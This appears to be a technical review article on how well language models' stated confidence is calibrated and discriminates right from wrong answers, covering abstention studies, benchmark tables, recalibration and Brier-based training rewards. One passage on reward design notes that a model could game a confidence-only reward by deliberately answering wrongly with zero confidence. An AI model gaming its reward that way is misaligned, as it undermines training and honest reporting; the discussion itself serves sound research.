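| Model | Instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer | Selective accuracy | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
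| GPT-5-mini | None | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 43% | 25% |
| GPT-5-mini | Guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% | 22% | 98% |
| o4-mini | None | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 21% | 97% |
| o4-mini | Guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% | 20% | 99% |

One added instruction raised the share of questions GPT-5-mini answered from 25% to 98%, although its knowledge was the same. Without the instruction, it chose fairly well which questions to answer. Guessing on nearly all the questions it had skipped raised the share of all questions it got right by only about 6 percentage points, so few of the withheld answers would have been right.

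The best model overall can therefore have a high hallucination rate. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, at maximum effort, led AA-Omniscience with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so each wrong answer carries a penalty of 1. Claude Fable 5.2 therefore answered about 12% of the questions wrong, and its hallucination rate was around 57%, compared with 8% for the small model LFM3-1.7B. GPT-6 Astra's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points while its hallucination rate fell, so it didn't simply give up right answers to avoid wrong ones. But we can't tell from the rate alone how much of the improvement came from better discrimination.

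### Acting on confidence instead of stating it

A model that reports 60% confidence may simply be producing a plausible number. Some researchers therefore look at what models do when they can decline a question. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know...*, an interim report on the forum LessWrong, describes a "Delegate Game" in which a model can answer a question or pass it to a teammate, after seeing some of the teammate's earlier results. The aim is to maximize the team's right answers, so the model should answer when it is more likely than the teammate to be right.

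The report measures the correlation between whether a model chose to answer a question and whether it had answered that question correctly beforehand. Most of the 11 models did better than chance, but the highest correlation was 0.32. Even this may overstate how much the models use an internal signal, because surface features such as question length also help predict success. The correlation depends less on the threshold for answering than the final score does. Grok-3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash delegated too often, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash delegated too rarely. The same tendencies appeared when the only alternative to answering was to pass, so misjudging the teammate probably wasn't the cause.

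Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, first asked GPT-4o 1,000 four-option questions and recorded its confidence, measured as the recalibrated probability of its chosen answer. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain. Confidence predicted abstention far better than the question's difficulty or its wording and topic did. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77%, which would be the right threshold if a correct answer gained one point, a wrong answer lost about 3.35 and abstaining scored zero.

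GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the questions, but its accuracy rose only from 63.7% overall to 69.1% on the rest. If each right answer earned 1 point and each wrong answer lost 3.35, it would have lost about 15 points per 100 questions, counting those it declined as zero. Selecting answers by its confidence could have worked much better. On a separate set of questions from the same source, its AUROC was 0.90. If that also held here, the same number of answers, chosen by highest confidence, would have been at least 81% right. The new prompt may explain part of the shortfall, since GPT-4o's preferred answer changed on 18% of the questions. The prompt also falsely warned that some questions might have no correct option, which may have encouraged needless abstention.

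Kumaran and colleagues tested whether confidence causes abstention by changing the internal activations of Gemma 3 27B. They added or subtracted a pattern that distinguished high-confidence from low-confidence questions. Abstention fell from 66.5% at the strongest low-confidence setting to 7.0% at the strongest high-confidence setting. This is good evidence that the pattern influences the decision to abstain, but weaker evidence that confidence in being right does, because they had selected the questions by how strongly the model preferred its best answer to abstaining. The pattern may therefore represent a preference for answering, and adding that preference would be expected to reduce abstention.

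*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) lets us compare decisions with correctness more directly. On multiple-choice questions from SimpleQA, GPT-4o abstained on 65% of those it had previously got right and 85% of those it had got wrong. Gemma 4 31B abstained on 14% and 17%, respectively. If we treat the choice to answer or abstain as a confidence score with two levels, its AUROC is 0.5 plus half the difference between these rates. Across four models and two datasets, this AUROC ranged from 0.51 to 0.61. Every model abstained more often on questions it had got wrong, but the decisions discriminated poorly between right and wrong answers.

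Models also have trouble adjusting their threshold for answering when asked. Kumaran and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer only if its confidence was above a stated threshold, which they varied from 0 to 100%. GPT-4o abstained more at higher thresholds, but their fitted model implies that at a stated threshold of 80%, it had to be about 99% confident to be as likely to answer as to abstain. With the same prompt, Gemma 3 27B abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%, so the researchers had to search through 20 rewordings for one that worked.

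In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) instead gave models the penalty for a wrong answer and left them to work out the threshold. As the penalty rose from 0.1 to 100, models hardly abstained more, even when told to use their confidence to decide. This seems to conflict with the follow-up by Kalai and colleagues, in which models did change how often they abstained, but that experiment used different models and questions. It also offered a reward for abstaining, which may be easier to act on than a penalty for errors.

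Wang and colleagues then applied the threshold rule to the models' stated confidence, instead of letting the models decide whether to answer. On the very difficult questions of Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, this improved the average score of all ten models. GPT-5-nano's score, adjusted for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.688 to −0.004. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models had useful information about their uncertainty but did not act on it. All ten scores were still below zero, however, so the models would have done better by never answering. Their stated confidence was badly calibrated on these questions, with ECEs between 0.47 and 0.85, and too many wrong answers had stated confidence above the threshold.

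## How well language models do on each measure

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues measured calibration and discrimination in four Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. The models were trained only to predict text, with no further training as assistants. Later studies of far more capable models have repeatedly found, as the 2022 study did, that a model's confidence often separates right answers from wrong ones even when the confidence values are poorly calibrated.

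### The 2022 results

On the multiple-choice questions of BIG-bench, a large public collection of tasks, the probabilities that the largest model gave to the lettered options closely matched how often those options were right. Calibration was better in larger models and when the models saw five worked examples first. But replacing the last option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration worse, and even the largest model chose the new option too rarely. With ordinary options, it only had to compare concrete answers with each other.

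They then asked the models to judge one answer at a time. For answers that people had written, the largest model's probability of "True", or P(True), was well calibrated except near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident. The model's own answers were harder to judge. Without worked examples from the same task, P(True) was noticeably higher for right answers than for wrong ones, but poorly calibrated. For instance, nearly every answer to an arithmetic question got more than 0.5. Adding examples improved calibration more than it improved the AUROC.

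Some of the good calibration was trivial. The smaller models got almost every question wrong in arithmetic, programming and school mathematics, and their P(True) was calibrated there only because they could predict failure every time, as the constant predictor does when the base rate is near 0.

The study gives exact figures for P(IK), the trained estimate of whether the model knows an answer. One version was trained only on trivia questions, and another on four kinds of question. Neither was trained on school mathematics. In the table, a question counts as known if more than half of the model's sampled answers to it were right.

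| Test questions | AUROC, trained on trivia | Brier score, trained on trivia | AUROC, trained on four kinds | Brier score, trained on four kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Missing words in passages | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| School mathematics | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

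On new trivia questions, P(IK) was very well calibrated. The version trained on trivia was even better at distinguishing the arithmetic questions the model could answer from those it couldn't, with an AUROC of 0.928, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated. Its Brier score on arithmetic was 0.194, whereas a calibrated predictor with that AUROC would score below 0.16 whatever the base rate. On the missing-word task, P(IK) was so low throughout that its Brier score was 0.431, far worse than the 0.25 that a constant prediction of 0.5 would get. Training on arithmetic and the missing-word task fixed most of these errors. Results on school mathematics also improved, but a good Brier score is easier to get there because the model got most of the questions wrong.

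P(IK) also depended on information in the prompt. The largest model predicted an 18% chance that it knew which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013. The prediction rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame came before the question.

It is less clear how much P(IK) reflects what the particular model knows. Kadavath and colleagues compared two models on the trivia questions that only one of them answered correctly. The first model's P(IK) averaged 0.463 on the questions only it got right and 0.408 on those only the other got right. For the second model, the averages were 0.477 and 0.409. Each model's P(IK) was higher on the questions it got right, but the differences were small, which suggests that much of P(IK)'s success comes from recognising questions that are hard for models in general.

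### Discrimination without calibration

In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) tested five open models on seven tasks. For the four tasks with a fixed set of answers, they measured confidence as the probability of the chosen answer relative to the others. For the other three (trivia with a source text, trivia without one, and school mathematics), they used a version of P(True) with the options "Yes" and "No". The table gives averages over the seven tasks.

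| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Qwen3-30B | 85.4% | 0.810 | 0.116 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.1% | 0.749 | 0.256 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 81.7% | 0.786 | 0.159 |
| GLM-4-9B | 77.3% | 0.792 | 0.111 |

All five models discriminate better than the two-level predictor, which has an AUROC of 0.738, but their ECEs are high. Gemma-3-4B comes closest to the overconfident predictor. Its ECE is not far below its error rate, which is the ECE it would have if it gave every answer a confidence of 1. On one set of yes/no questions, it got 16.1% wrong and had an ECE of 0.154. But its AUROC there was 0.788, so it still tended to give correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones.

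On some tasks, GLM-4-9B was well calibrated and also good at telling its correct answers from its incorrect ones. On a test of common sense, it had an AUROC of 0.833 and an ECE of 0.025. On trivia without a source text, its AUROC was somewhat lower, at 0.748, but its ECE was much higher, at 0.315. The two tests used different confidence signals as well as different questions, so either could explain the change in results.

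Some leading commercial models state very high confidence in nearly all their answers. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, asked models from six companies 41 questions about a set of invented financial documents, three times each. The models had only the documents they needed in the "clean" version, but had to find these in a larger collection in the "buried" version. The models stated their confidence on a scale from 0 to 100.

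In the clean version, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave all 123 of its answers a confidence of at least 90. Its average confidence was 98.5, but only 82.9% of the answers were right. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 used a wider range of confidences. Both models are among the newest with published results of this kind, although both already have successors. Sánchez doesn't report ECE or AUROC, but gives the number of right answers in four confidence bands (below 60, 60–79, 80–89 and 90–100), from which rough values of both can be calculated.

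| Model | Version | Accuracy | Answers at 90–100 | ECE from bands | AUROC from bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Clean | 83% | 100% | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Buried | 79% | 96% | 0.19 | 0.57 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Clean | 89% | 79% | 0.05 | 0.72 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Buried | 81% | 69% | 0.10 | 0.70 |

The last row leaves out four answers for which Claude Fable 5 gave no number. GPT-5.6 Sol is clearly overconfident, but its low AUROCs may understate its discrimination, because the bands would hide a tendency to state, say, 99 for right answers and 97 for wrong ones. However, anyone reading the percentages would see little difference between 97 and 99.

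### Confidence before and after answering

*Beyond Calibration* reports ECE and AUROC for two commercial models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 750 trivia questions, 500 mathematics problems and 400 logic puzzles. Each model stated its confidence as a percentage before answering, and again with its answer in view.

| Model | Questions | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
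| GPT-5.4 | Trivia | 0.195 | 0.194 | 0.567 | 0.606 |
| | Mathematics | 0.381 | 0.315 | 0.719 | 0.751 |
| | Logic | 0.483 | 0.286 | 0.679 | 0.690 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Trivia | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.656 | 0.703 |
| | Mathematics | 0.188 | 0.108 | 0.500 | 0.791 |
| | Logic | 0.341 | 0.472 | 0.767 | 0.695 |

GPT-5.4's confidence discriminated between its correct and incorrect answers on mathematics but was not calibrated, and on trivia it showed little discrimination or calibration. Before Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted the mathematics problems, its confidence was no better than chance at separating those it would solve from those it wouldn't, although the 95% interval for its AUROC, about 0.41 to 0.59, leaves room for a weak signal. When an answer was available to it, its AUROC rose to 0.791, an improvement far too large to be chance.

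The limit on answer length may explain part of the improvement. The study capped every answer at 450 tokens, which is short for a hard mathematics problem. If the cap cut off some answers before they reached a result, the model could easily have detected this afterwards but could hardly have predicted it from the question.

Seeing the answer didn't always improve the models' confidence estimates. On logic puzzles, Claude Sonnet 4.6's ECE rose from 0.341 to 0.472, and its AUROC appeared to fall. Two annotators sorted 200 wrong answers by the kind of mistake. Answers with made-up facts or misused theorems had the highest average confidence, at 0.84 before answering and 0.76 after. Answers with flawed reasoning had the lowest, so the models' confidence seems to have partly reflected how much difficulty they had with a problem.

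### Calibration without discrimination

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an AUROC of 0.500 on mathematics, the same as a constant predictor, but its ECE at that point was 0.188, so it was not well calibrated either. Models rarely have both a low ECE and an AUROC near chance on the same questions. Of the 35 combinations of model and task that Xie and colleagues report, seven have an ECE below 0.1, and all seven have an AUROC of at least 0.77.

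In *Beyond Calibration*, the closest real example of good calibration without discrimination is Claude Sonnet 4.6 on trivia. Its predictions before answering had an ECE of 0.071 and an AUROC of 0.656, which is weak discrimination but clearly better than chance. The stated confidence of the small Qwen2.5 models that Ghosh and colleagues tested is similar.

The clearest case of good calibration with poor discrimination comes from Grimbly, who recalibrated the percentages that models stated for the exam questions in African languages. On separate test questions, the ECE was then only 0.04, while the AUROC stayed near chance. The case is artificial because the recalibration, rather than the models themselves, produced the low ECE.

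Models with nearly constant confidence are rarely calibrated, because that confidence would have to be close to the base rate, the share of their answers that are correct. Their confidence tends to stay near the top of the scale, well above their accuracy. The small models of 2022 were an exception because they got nearly everything wrong, which made the base rate easy to guess.

### Differences between languages and kinds of question

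Calibration and discrimination don't always vary together from one language to another. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, tested 23 versions of open models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each of seven languages. They measured confidence using token probabilities, agreement between ten samples, stated percentages, and verbal hedges such as "probably", which they converted to numbers using native speakers' ratings.

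Averaged over all of these, English did best on every measure. It had significantly better ECE than every other language except French, and significantly better AUROC than French. German and Hindi had significantly worse ECE than English, but their AUROC was not significantly different. A difference that isn't significant may still be real, so this is only a hint that a language can affect calibration more than discrimination, or the reverse.

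In the African languages that Grimbly studied, calibration and discrimination were both poor. Stated confidence, which ordinary users can ask for, had an AUROC of 0.54, compared with 0.71 in English. It was also worse calibrated than token probabilities (an ECE of 0.561 against 0.429), although the two were about equally well calibrated in English.

A model's knowledge of the subject may matter more than the language of the question. In *Beyond Calibration*, translating trivia questions into Marathi, an Indian language, changed the ECE by at most about 0.05. But on 201 new questions about local events in the Marathi-speaking region, GPT-5.4's predictions before answering had an ECE of 0.421 and an AUROC of 0.521, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's had an ECE of 0.378 and an AUROC of 0.558. A lack of local knowledge may not explain the whole drop in performance, because the new questions also differed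 from the trivia in other ways. For example, people marked the answers by hand and could give partial credit.

ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, compared 15 commercial models on four deliberately different kinds of four-choice question. Some were about physical situations, such as where a marble ends up when someone turns over a mug with a hole in it. Others required exact calculation or recall of a particular word in a well-known book. The last kind was practically unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. There were 50 of each, and every model answered them all three times. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question answered them once.

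The benchmark's results don't include AUROC, but we can compare each model's Brier score with the score it would get if its confidence always equaled its overall accuracy. Subtracting the actual score from this constant-confidence score gives resolution minus the calibration term.

| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score of a constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
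| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

The first three have almost the same Brier score, but for different reasons. More of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's score comes from getting answers right. Claude Opus 4.6's confidence ratings improve on giving the same confidence for every answer by 0.079, compared with 0.040 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and the volunteer's improve on it by even more. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite would have scored far better with the same confidence for every answer.

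ffrench-Constant and colleagues use a single baseline of 0.1875 for everyone, the score of someone who guesses at random and always states 25%. Five models did worse, including Claude Opus 4.1. But that baseline suits a test-taker who is right a quarter of the time. Compared with a constant at its own accuracy, Claude Opus 4.1's confidence was informative.

Some of this information may come only from recognising the kind of question, as the two-level predictor does. Nearly all the models found the calculations easy, and no model could know the colour of the kiosk. On the unknowable questions, the models were underconfident. They usually stated 25% but were right considerably more often. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was also severely overconfident about physical situations and remembered words, so its poor overall calibration combines underconfidence on some kinds of question with overconfidence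 on others.

### Rounded percentages and the choice of scale

Models asked to state their confidence from 0 to 100 use few of the 101 possible values. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) tested six models on general knowledge, school mathematics and questions that invite common misconceptions. Each model used between 15 and 28 different values, and the three it used most made up between 78% and 92% of its ratings. GPT-5.2 gave a confidence of 95 for 42% of its answers, and 85% of those answers were right. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 for 68% of its answers, and only 79% of those were right.

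Rounding stated confidence makes ECE unstable. Llama 4 Maverick most often stated 90, which lies on the boundary between two of the ten usual bins. More than a third of its answers change bins depending on whether 90 is grouped with the eighties or the nineties. Rounding also limits discrimination, because answers with the same confidence can't be ranked against each other.

GPT-5.2 still did well on both measures, with an AUROC of 0.88 and an ECE of 0.08. Gemini 3.1 Pro's figures are harder to reconcile. Dai and Wang report an AUROC of 0.79 and an overall accuracy of 78%. But if 79% of the answers it gave with a confidence of 100 were right, barely above its overall accuracy, its AUROC on a single set of questions could not exceed about 0.57. The published figures are averages over three sets, which may explain part of the discrepancy but probably not all of it.

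The scale also affected M-ratio. Asking for a number from 0 to 20 gave a higher M-ratio than 0 to 100 for all six models and for a seventh added for this test. The gain was small for GPT-5.2, from 0.92 to 0.95, and larger for Llama 4 Maverick, from 0.82 to 0.89. A scale from 0 to 5 was too coarse. With a scale from 60 to 100, the models' answers still clustered near the top, and GPT-5.2's M-ratio fell to 0.69. On an unusual scale from 3 to 38, the models often chose numbers well outside the range, up to 21% of the time for Qwen3-30B.

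The M-ratios warrant some caution because Dai and Wang calculated both $d'$ and meta-$d'$ from how confidence relates to correctness, and Cacioli abandoned a similar method for open questions. The clustering is simpler to measure and more convincing. If changing the scale's endpoints changes how informative the confidence is, a stated percentage partly reflects which numbers a model tends to write.

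### Other obstacles to comparison

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six open models on the same answers, presented either as the model's own earlier message or as part of the user's message. On average, the models were more confident in answers that appeared to be their own, by 0.16 for P(True), 0.18 for stated percentages and 0.27 for verbal ratings such as "very high". Presenting them this way also raised the average ECE, by between 0.10 and 0.26 depending on the signal.

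Calibration also varied widely between signals. The chat version of Llama 3.1 70B had an ECE of 0.113 with P(True), 0.414 with stated percentages and 0.451 with verbal ratings. These figures are not comparable with most others, because Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about all four options of each question, three of which are always wrong. A model that tends to agree with whatever it is shown will score much worse on this test than on one that asks only about its preferred answer.

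A signal that works for multiple-choice questions may fail in free text, where fluent wording gets high token probabilities whether or not it is true. In the study by Terranova and colleagues, the probability of the option letter was the best-calibrated signal for multiple-choice questions. When medium-sized models answered in their own words, without options, average token probability had an ECE of 0.537, worse than the 0.490 for verbal hedges.

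Differences in accuracy distort comparisons of ECE in both directions. Qwen3-30B had an ECE of 0.026 on school mathematics, but it answered 96.4% of the questions correctly, so always giving a confidence of 1 would have produced an ECE of 0.036. Grimbly found that ECE was 0.19 higher in the African languages than in English overall, but 0.09 lower than on English questions hard enough to bring accuracy down to the same level, because the models were confidently wrong about many of those hard questions. AUROC tended to rise with accuracy across models and languages, as usual.

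Refusals also need a score, and ffrench-Constant and colleagues treated each one as a random guess with 25% confidence. But most refusals to recall a word from a book were about copyright, so they don't show whether the model knew the word.

Marking errors can make a model look more overconfident than it is, because a right answer marked wrong usually has high confidence. Such errors affected Sánchez's results, as they had Cacioli's trivia results. For example, the automatic marking rejected "$8.4M" where the expected answer was "$8.4 million". A more lenient program accepted 46 more answers, spread over 10 of the 41 questions. In the original marking of the buried version, 72% of the answers marked wrong had a stated confidence of at least 80. After provisional corrections, this fell to about 50%.

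With so few questions, Claude Fable 5's AUROC of 0.72 in the clean version depends on just 13 wrong answers. The model answered every question three times, so some of these may be the same mistake repeated, and correcting the marking of one question could change the figure noticeably.

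## What recalibration and training change

Recalibration fits a map from a predictor's confidence to its observed accuracy, using answers whose correctness we know. The simplest such map is temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of every confidence by one fitted number, the temperature *T*:

$$\log\frac{c_{\text{new}}}{1-c_{\text{new}}} = \frac{1}{T}\log\frac{c}{1-c}.$$

A temperature above 1 pulls confidences towards 0.5. Brom and Weigang fitted a temperature of 1.77 for the multilingual version of Laya, and this more than halved its ECE. That temperature turns a confidence of 0.95 into 0.84. Platt scaling rescales the log-odds and adds a constant, and isotonic regression can fit any map that never decreases.

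### What recalibration can't change

Applying a strictly increasing map to confidence scores does not change AUROC, because the answers stay in the same order. *proxymate* (2026) proves this and concludes that a score with poor discrimination needs replacing, since no such map improves its discrimination. In *CRS-Bench* (2026), a test of medical image models, recalibration cut ECE by 54% to 77% but changed AUROC by only about 0.001 on average.

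The result does not hold for maps with flat stretches, because these create ties, although *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (2026) extends it to them. A map that sends both 0.99 and 0.95 to 0.7 lowers the overconfident predictor's AUROC from 1 to 0.5. Temperature scaling can also reorder answers when it acts on several options at once. Suppose a model gives 0.6 and 0.4 to two options on one question, and 0.58, 0.14, 0.14 and 0.14 to four options on another. A temperature of 0.5 squares these probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. The top options then get 0.69 and 0.85, so their order reverses.

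Transforming confidence scores without using any other input cannot add information about correctness, whether or not the transformation is increasing. It can relabel or merge groups of answers that share the same confidence, but it cannot split them. Merging two groups replaces their accuracies with the average, which can lower resolution but not raise it. If a predictor gives every wrong answer higher confidence than every correct one, reversing its scores raises its AUROC from 0 to 1 but leaves its resolution unchanged, because that was already at its maximum.

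The constant predictor therefore stays constant under every map. If the base rate changes, recalibration can move its 0.7 to the new rate, but its AUROC remains 0.5. Isotonic regression would bring the overconfident predictor's Brier score to 0. Temperature scaling can lower it only to 0.178, because it can't move a confidence from above 0.5 to below. The temperature that achieves this score, about 3.8, gives 0.77 to the right answers and 0.68 to the wrong ones.

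Once a predictor is calibrated, the variance of its confidences equals its resolution, so if it discriminates poorly, its confidences fall in a narrow range. Hedna, Strich and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation*, found that temperature and Platt scaling narrowed a Llama model's stated confidence to between 0.44 and 0.56. They consider this a drawback of recalibration, but if the stated confidence barely separates right answers from wrong ones, a wider range would be miscalibrated.

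### What right-or-wrong feedback can teach

Training can improve discrimination because it can change what the confidence depends on. In most training of this kind, the only feedback is whether each answer was right. *Disproving the Feasibility of Learned Confidence Calibration Under Binary Supervision* (Nair and Sinaga, 2025) claims to prove that such feedback can never train a model to express confidence that is both calibrated and varied.

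Their main argument is that feedback on one answer carries at most one bit of information, while telling eight confidence levels apart takes three bits. This is true of one answer, but training uses thousands. Similarly, a coin's bias can be estimated much more accurately from a thousand tosses than from one.

They also argue that every right answer pulls its confidence towards 1 by the same rule, so all right answers must end up with the same confidence. This leaves out the wrong answers. Under the Brier score, each right answer pulls the confidence *c* up with a force proportional to $1-c$, and each wrong answer pulls it down with a force proportional to *c*. If a share *a* of the answers to similar questions is right, the forces balance when

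$$a(1-c) = (1-a)\,c, \quad\text{that is, when } c = a.$$

On the example model's answers, a learner that can recognise the subject would learn to predict 0.9 for geography and 0.5 for chemistry, as the two-level predictor does. Nair and Sinaga prove that the true conditional probability minimises the Brier score, as it does for any proper scoring rule.

Their experiments don't support the claim either. To pass, a method needed an ECE below 0.1 and a standard deviation of confidence above 0.15, and none of their 12 combinations of training method and image dataset met both conditions. But on one of the three datasets, the handwritten digits of MNIST, accuracy was above 99%, so even a perfect predictor, giving 1 to every right answer and 0 to every wrong one, would have a standard deviation below 0.1 and fail. On their synthetic medical data, ordinary right-or-wrong training met both conditions,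 with an ECE of 0.019 and a standard deviation of 0.202. Kadavath and colleagues had also trained P(IK) on only right-or-wrong labels, and it was well calibrated and informative on new trivia questions.

The remaining difficulty is practical, because the learner can't infer a question's success rate from a single outcome. It has to generalise from similar questions, and may do so badly.

### Adding a Brier term to the reward

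In reinforcement learning, a model samples answers, and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever confidence the model states. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract the squared error of the stated confidence. With *y* = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward and its expected value for an answer with probability *p* of being right are

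$$R = y - (c-y)^2, \qquad E[R] = p^2 - (c-p)^2.$$

The best confidence to report is *p*, the probability that the answer is right. This gives an expected reward of $p^2$, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Without the reward for correctness, it could score perfectly by deliberately answering wrongly with confidence 0. The logarithmic score can favor deliberate mistakes even with that reward, because its penalties are unbounded. An answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, less than the 0 for a deliberate mistake.

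Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B separately on mathematics and on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. The table shows results on new questions of the same kind as in training.

| Questions | Reward | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | None (before training) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| | Correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| | Correctness and Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
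| Mathematics | None (before training) | 56.1% | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| | Correctness | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| | Correctness and Brier term | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 |

The Brier term improved both calibration and discrimination with almost no loss of accuracy, but the gain in calibration is much more impressive. On HotpotQA the Brier score after training was 0.21, compared with 0.235 for a constant confidence equal to the model's accuracy. Some of the discrimination may also come from an easy cue, since the researchers had removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions.

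Some of this information was already in the model. After training for correctness alone, its stated confidence on HotpotQA had an AUROC of 0.50, while the token probabilities of its answers had an AUROC of 0.72. The Brier term may have partly taught the model to state what its token probabilities already reflected.

### Confidence before and after reasoning

Finlay and colleagues trained models with 7 and 30 billion parameters on mathematics problems with numerical answers. Alongside a reward for correctness, they used two rewards based on squared error. The first compares a model's confidence before reasoning with its success rate over several attempts at the question, and the second compares its confidence after answering with the correctness of that answer.

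On new problems of this kind, the ECE of the smaller model's confidence after answering fell from 0.208 to 0.028, and its AUROC rose from 0.644 to 0.806. For the larger model, ECE fell from 0.137 to 0.022 and AUROC rose from 0.609 to 0.797. These figures are slightly too favorable, because the researchers used the same test problems to choose which stage of training to report.

Finlay and colleagues suspect that one of their comparison methods produced a nearly constant predictor, and their other results support this. With this method, the 30-billion-parameter model gave its confidence only before reasoning, and was rewarded for matching that confidence to its success rate on each question. On mathematics its ECE was 0.023, about as good as the main method's, but its AUROC was 0.508. A constant confidence of about 0.80 would reproduce its ECE and Brier score on all four sets of questions.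 On SimpleQA, where the model was right 5% of the time, its ECE was 0.756.

### Why training gets stuck at high confidence

Reinforcement learning can only reward confidences that the model actually states. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* found that three open models stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their responses before training, and that they favoured a few high values even when they were wrong. If the model states value *i* with probability $\pi_i$, the training signal for that value is

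$$\pi_i\,(u_i - J),$$

where $u_i$ is the expected reward for stating it and *J* is the average over all values. A confidence of 0.3 may be much better than 0.95 on a hard question, but if the model states it once in a thousand times, training hardly reinforces it.

The study followed Qwen3-8B through training with three confidence rewards. ECE improved, falling from about 0.25 to 0.08–0.14, but AUROC worsened, falling from 0.71–0.74 to 0.64–0.68. The model had shifted among a few favoured confidence values until they roughly matched its accuracy on average.

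However, the Brier reward of Damani and colleagues raised average AUROC from 0.719 to 0.824 on the study's eight mathematics benchmarks. The results may conflict because training discarded questions the model always got right or always got wrong, which are the easiest to tell apart. Even so, confidence varied too little with difficulty. Accuracy was 39 percentage points lower on one mathematics benchmark than on another, but mean confidence was only about 10 points lower.

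The proposed remedy is a round of supervised training before the reinforcement learning. For each question, the researchers sampled 50 answers and set each answer's target confidence halfway between the success rate and that answer's correctness (1 if right, 0 if wrong). At a success rate of 70%, a right answer gets 0.85 and a wrong one 0.35. They then selected the same number of examples for each target value, so that the model would also be trained to state low confidences. On the mathematics benchmarks, adding this round before training with the Brier reward lowered the ECE from 0.145 to 0.086 and raised the AUROC from 0.824 to 0.863.

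ECE and AUROC didn't always improve together. On DROP, a reading test, one of the other rewards had produced an ECE of 0.023 but an AUROC of only 0.593, with confidence clustered around the model's accuracy of 83%. The preparation raised AUROC to 0.759 but also raised ECE to 0.136, and the Brier score got worse.

### Learning from the model's own judgement

Hedna and colleagues use no right-or-wrong labels. They compare the original model's P(True) for its answer with its P(True) for alternative answers, and train the model to move its stated confidence a small step towards the result. They tested four small models on a stream of 2,000 questions, training on some of the questions as they went.

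| Model | ECE before | ECE of the judgement | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC of the judgement | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B | 0.170 | 0.065 | 0.050 | 0.510 | 0.694 | 0.587 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.225 | 0.120 | 0.083 | 0.684 | 0.718 | 0.643 |
| Gemma 2-2B | 0.256 | 0.141 | 0.056 | 0.558 | 0.650 | 0.548 |
| Phi 3.5-Mini | 0.251 | 0.154 | 0.110 | 0.600 | 0.675 | 0.521 |

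The trained confidence has a lower ECE than the judgement it learned from, a result Hedna and colleagues emphasise, but the judgement discriminates better in all four models and has the better Brier score in three. Training preserved the general level of the judgement but lost much of its information about particular answers. The calibration is also somewhat fragile, since presenting the four question sets in reverse order raised Llama 3.1-8B's ECE from 0.083 to 0.189.

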